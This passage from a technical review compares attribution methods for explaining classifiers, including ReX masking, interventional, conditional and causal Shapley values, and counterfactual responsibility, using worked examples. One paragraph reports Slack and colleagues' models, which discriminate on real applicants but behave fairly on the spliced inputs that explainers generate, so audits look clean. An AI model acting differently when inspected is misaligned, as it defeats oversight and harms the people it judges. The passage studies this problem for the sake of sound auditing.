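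Chockler and colleagues defend masking in ReX on similar grounds. Their earlier points were that covering one pixel changes no other and that a partly covered photograph is a valid image. They also argue that a network classifies data, not the scene the data represent. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), which builds on the ReX definitions, makes the same assumption of independence between pixels.

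Chockler took a different position in her paper with Halpern. They write that pixels are generally not independent in practice, because a cat's eye should appear below its ear, and that they assume independence to make explanations easier to extract. Their example seems to show only that the pixels are correlated, since the cat determines both groups. Painting over the ear in the photograph doesn't change the eye, so the pixels are still causally independent by their own definition.

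### Independent inputs in unfamiliar combinations

These arguments establish that an analyst can set each input separately, but not that the network has learned anything about the resulting combination. An abalone's length and weight, for instance, are causally independent as inputs to a program, yet no abalone has the length of a large one and the weight of a small one. Conversely, a job often leads to savings, but if many customers have one without the other, the training data for a bank's program include every combination.

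Chockler and colleagues' point about valid images addresses familiarity, but only for images with a small part hidden. In their example, the "Photobombing" collection, the added patches apparently hide about 8 per cent of each picture, and a network may well have learned from photographs with that much hidden. But to confirm a typical explanation for a convolutional network, ReX replaces 95 per cent or more of the image with a uniform value, and hardly any training photographs look like that.

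An off-distribution query still yields a true causal statement about the network. If we black out patches of the flatworm photograph and the network returns "crossword puzzle", then masking those patches changed the label. The dispute is over whether this helps explain why the original photograph was labelled "flatworm".

### Two features that always agree

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the dispute with a very small example. Two features, each 0 or 1, are always equal. Half of the data are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The classifier is f = x1, so it ignores x2. For the input (1,1), the scores of x1 and x2 are:

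| Score | Free changes | Observed inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Counterfactual responsibility | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The average output is 1/2. In the interventional version, fixing x1 at 1 raises the average to 1, while fixing x2 leaves it at 1/2, so x1 gets all the credit. In the conditional version, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so conditioning on either feature raises the expected output to 1. Whichever feature comes first in the ordering therefore gets the whole rise of 1/2, and each comes first half the time, so each gets a credit of 1/4.

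The usual definition of counterfactual responsibility allows any change to the input. Changing x1 alone then reverses the decision, and x2 belongs to no minimal set of features whose change reverses it. If we instead allow only changes that lead to another input found in the data, the only such input is (0,0), so both features have to change together and each gets a responsibility of 1/2.

Using only inputs from the data distribution thus gives half of the credit to a feature that the classifier never uses, which Janzing and colleagues regard as a serious flaw. They explain that this result is still consistent with the null player axiom. The axiom gives 0 to a feature that never changes the value function, and the conditional value function changes when we learn x2, even though the classifier ignores it.

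But the interventional scores have the same weakness here as in the job and savings example. A network that computed x2 instead would make the same decision on every real input. Its conditional scores would still be 1/4 each, but its interventional scores would be 0 and 1/2. Someone should prefer free changes if they think the two networks differ in a way that matters, but not if they think both make the same decisions for the same reasons.

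Restricting which changes to a photograph are allowed can rule out a plausible explanation. Chockler and Halpern describe a collection in which every photograph shows a whole cat. If the body alone is enough for the label "cat", changing the pixels of the head never alters a label, so the head doesn't meet their requirement that it be part of an actual cause. The head can meet it only if we also allow images in which the rest of the cat is hidden, so they consider it crucial in this example to allow all images.

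### Behaviour that real inputs never trigger

Kumar and colleagues object that free changes make an explanation depend on properties of the model that are irrelevant to what it learned. In their example, a table has two independent columns, X1 and X2, and an engineer adds a third, X3 = X1 × X2. If we keep X1 = 2 and X2 = 3 but draw X3 from another row, we might get −1, although X3 can only be 6. The model was not trained on any row with a wrong product, so its output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

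Janzing and colleagues' principle can resolve this case. If the bank's system calculates X3 from X1 and X2, then those two are its real inputs, and we should change only them and let the system recalculate X3. The abalone's length and weight are a harder case because no formula in the program connects them.

Deliberate deception is a more serious problem. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the splices that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations make the models look fair. The interventional Shapley values of such a model can be accurate, since they describe its average response and most of that average comes from splices. But the discriminating part of the model judges every real applicant. Neither better sampling nor the causal argument would help, because the explanation is already correct but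 mostly describes how the model behaves on splices.

Kumar and colleagues do not recommend the conditional version either, and call the choice a catch-22. Conditional values require extra modelling, and they can change when a duplicate column is included. In the earlier example with two equal features, x1 gets 1/2 if we leave x2 off the list and 1/4 if we include it. If one column is a sensitive feature and another duplicates it, two fairness audits of the same program can produce different figures because only one includes the duplicate.

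A definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suggests a middle position that accepts free changes to inputs while responding to Kumar and colleagues' objection. It counts an attribution as faithful only if the scores predict the effects of a given kind of intervention and training prepared the model for that kind. For masking, the model must have seen masked inputs during training. By this standard, black masks could explain a network fine-tuned on blacked-out patches, but not an ordinary ResNet-50, however well the scores predicted its responses. The definition doesn't show that explanations meeting this proposed standard are more useful.

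### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argued that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on what the explanation is for. Interventional values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional values also reflect correlations between features, which makes them true to the data. The choice matters only if features are correlated, so they suggested looking for ways to rewrite a model in terms of independent underlying factors.

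A developer debugging a classifier usually wants to know which columns it uses. If the bank is about to remove x2 from its form, it matters that the classifier ignores x2, and only free changes reveal this. Sarpong and Commey also recommend interventional values for debugging and conditional values for measuring how informative a feature is. Developers can still misinterpret the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but used it anyway to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

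An auditor may need to know both whether a model uses race and whether its decisions vary with race, and neither the interventional nor the conditional Shapley value answers both questions. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey records from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI had an interventional value of 0 but a nonzero conditional value, because it is correlated with features the model does use. If the missing feature were race, a nonzero conditional value might reveal that the model relied on a stand-in for race, but the value would also be nonzero if race merely correlated with a legitimate reason for the decision. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can find stand-ins too. If a company might be hiding its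 model's use of race, even an interventional value of 0 doesn't prove that the model ignores race, as Slack and colleagues' models show.

**Recourse.** A rejected loan applicant wants to know what she could change to be approved. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to LendingClub records to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, changed up to ten of them to the population average in that order, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was guaranteed because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional value is exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when we set that feature to its average, so no other ranking could have done better.

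The off-distribution objection is weaker for recourse. If the applicant submits a new form with one entry changed, the program will run on exactly that input, and its output will be the decision she gets, however unusual the combination of entries. But she may not be able to change only one entry. A new job may also change her savings, and she can't set her age to the average.

An applicant can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct Shapley value. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average output is 0. An applicant with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, so her feature has a Shapley value of 2. Since her x is above average and its Shapley value is positive, she might try to raise x further, but any change would lower her output. Counterfactual responsibility is closer to what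 she needs because it comes from a specific set of changes that reverses the decision, though she may be unable to make those changes.

A biologist may use a model only to find out which genes affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, and both did better than a random ranking.

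The gain seems to come from spreading credit over correlated genes, not from avoiding unrealistic inputs. When Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, interventional values worked about as well as conditional values had with Lasso. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Spreading credit also raises the rank of genes that are merely correlated with a gene that has a real effect, so such a ranking is at best a shortlist for laboratory tests. *FADO* (2026) explicitly separates real effects from correlation for tabular data by estimating how the outcome itself would change on average after an intervention on each feature. It uses five small causal models to show that ranking features by this effect can give a different order from SHAP's.

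Researchers were still divided between conditional and interventional Shapley values in 2026. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to the interventional version. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from the data and the predictions without querying the model. It can't test how the model responds to a changed input, so its explanations can be true only to the data.

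### Causal Shapley values

Recourse and science both depend on how features affect one another in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) builds these effects into the value function. The formula is again E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], but the intervention changes the customer herself instead of the entries on her form. If savings depend on having a job, giving a customer a job also changes her savings, but giving her savings does not get her a job.

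Heskes and colleagues split each causal Shapley value into a direct effect, which is the model's response to the feature itself, and an indirect effect, which comes from the other features that the intervention changes. They object that interventional Shapley values, which contain only direct effects, ignore root causes such as a genetic marker that acts through other features.

The causal Shapley values of x1 and x2 in the equal-features example depend on why the two features always agree. An asymmetric version, based on earlier work by Frye, Feige and Rowat, counts only the orderings in which causes come before their effects:

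| Why x1 and x2 agree | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| x1 determines x2 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Something else determines both | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| x2 determines x1 | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |

In the last row, x2 gets credit although the classifier ignores it, because changing x2 in the world would change x1. The asymmetric version gives x2 all the credit. The data are the same in every row, so observing more customers would not tell us which row applies. In the upper two rows, the scores equal the interventional ones, and computing them requires the classifier's outputs for (1,0) and (0,1). A correct causal analysis can therefore require the queries that Kumar and colleagues distrust.

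Heskes and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. The interventional values attributed both predictions mostly to temperature, so the two explanations were similar. The causal values also gave credit to the season, which makes 13°C cool for October but warm for December. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanations closer to how people explain events, by comparing them with what is normal in the circumstances, but they leave user studies to future work. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the two similar explanations are correct if the model responded to temperature in the same way on both days.

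To compute causal Shapley values, we need at least a partial order of causes and effects. For features with the same place in the order, we also need to know whether they influence one another or only share a hidden cause. We then have to estimate how the features depend on one another. Heskes and colleagues did this by assuming that the features follow a normal distribution. Even with a complete causal graph, we cannot always calculate the effect of an intervention from observed data.

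Related methods require different amounts of causal knowledge. According to *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), do-Shapley values, which explain the real outcome instead of the model's prediction, require the full causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) infers the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, a standard method that tests for statistical independence. Such tests can't determine the direction of an effect between just two features, as the equal-features example shows.

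A mistake in the causal assumptions can change the scores considerably. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a network that computes XOR on two independent features, which both score 1/4 when the output is 1. If we assume that one feature precedes the other but does not affect it, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 1/2, while the symmetric causal scores stay the same. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) leaves the sensitivity of do-Shapley values to a wrong graph for future research.

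Causal Shapley values still explain the model's output, which can mislead a scientist. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a chain in which X causes M and M causes Y, with a model that predicts M from X and Y. Changing Y cannot affect M, but the model uses Y to predict M, so Y gets a causal Shapley value of 0.125 by their calculation.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) raises a similar objection about suppressors, features that help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose one medical sensor measures a patient's condition plus background noise, and a second measures the noise alone. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. If the noise averages 0 and the second reading is *c*, the causal Shapley value of that reading is −*c*/2, although the noise is unrelated to the patient's condition. *cc-Shapley* calls such a negative score false. That is fair if we are studying the condition,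 but the model does subtract the reading, and a developer would want to know that.

Causal Shapley values do not make queries on photographs more realistic. The objects and the lighting determine all the pixels, and no pixel causes another. When features are correlated only through a shared cause, intervening on some of them does not change the distribution of the others. The causal Shapley values of the pixels therefore equal the interventional ones, and computing them requires the same spliced photographs.
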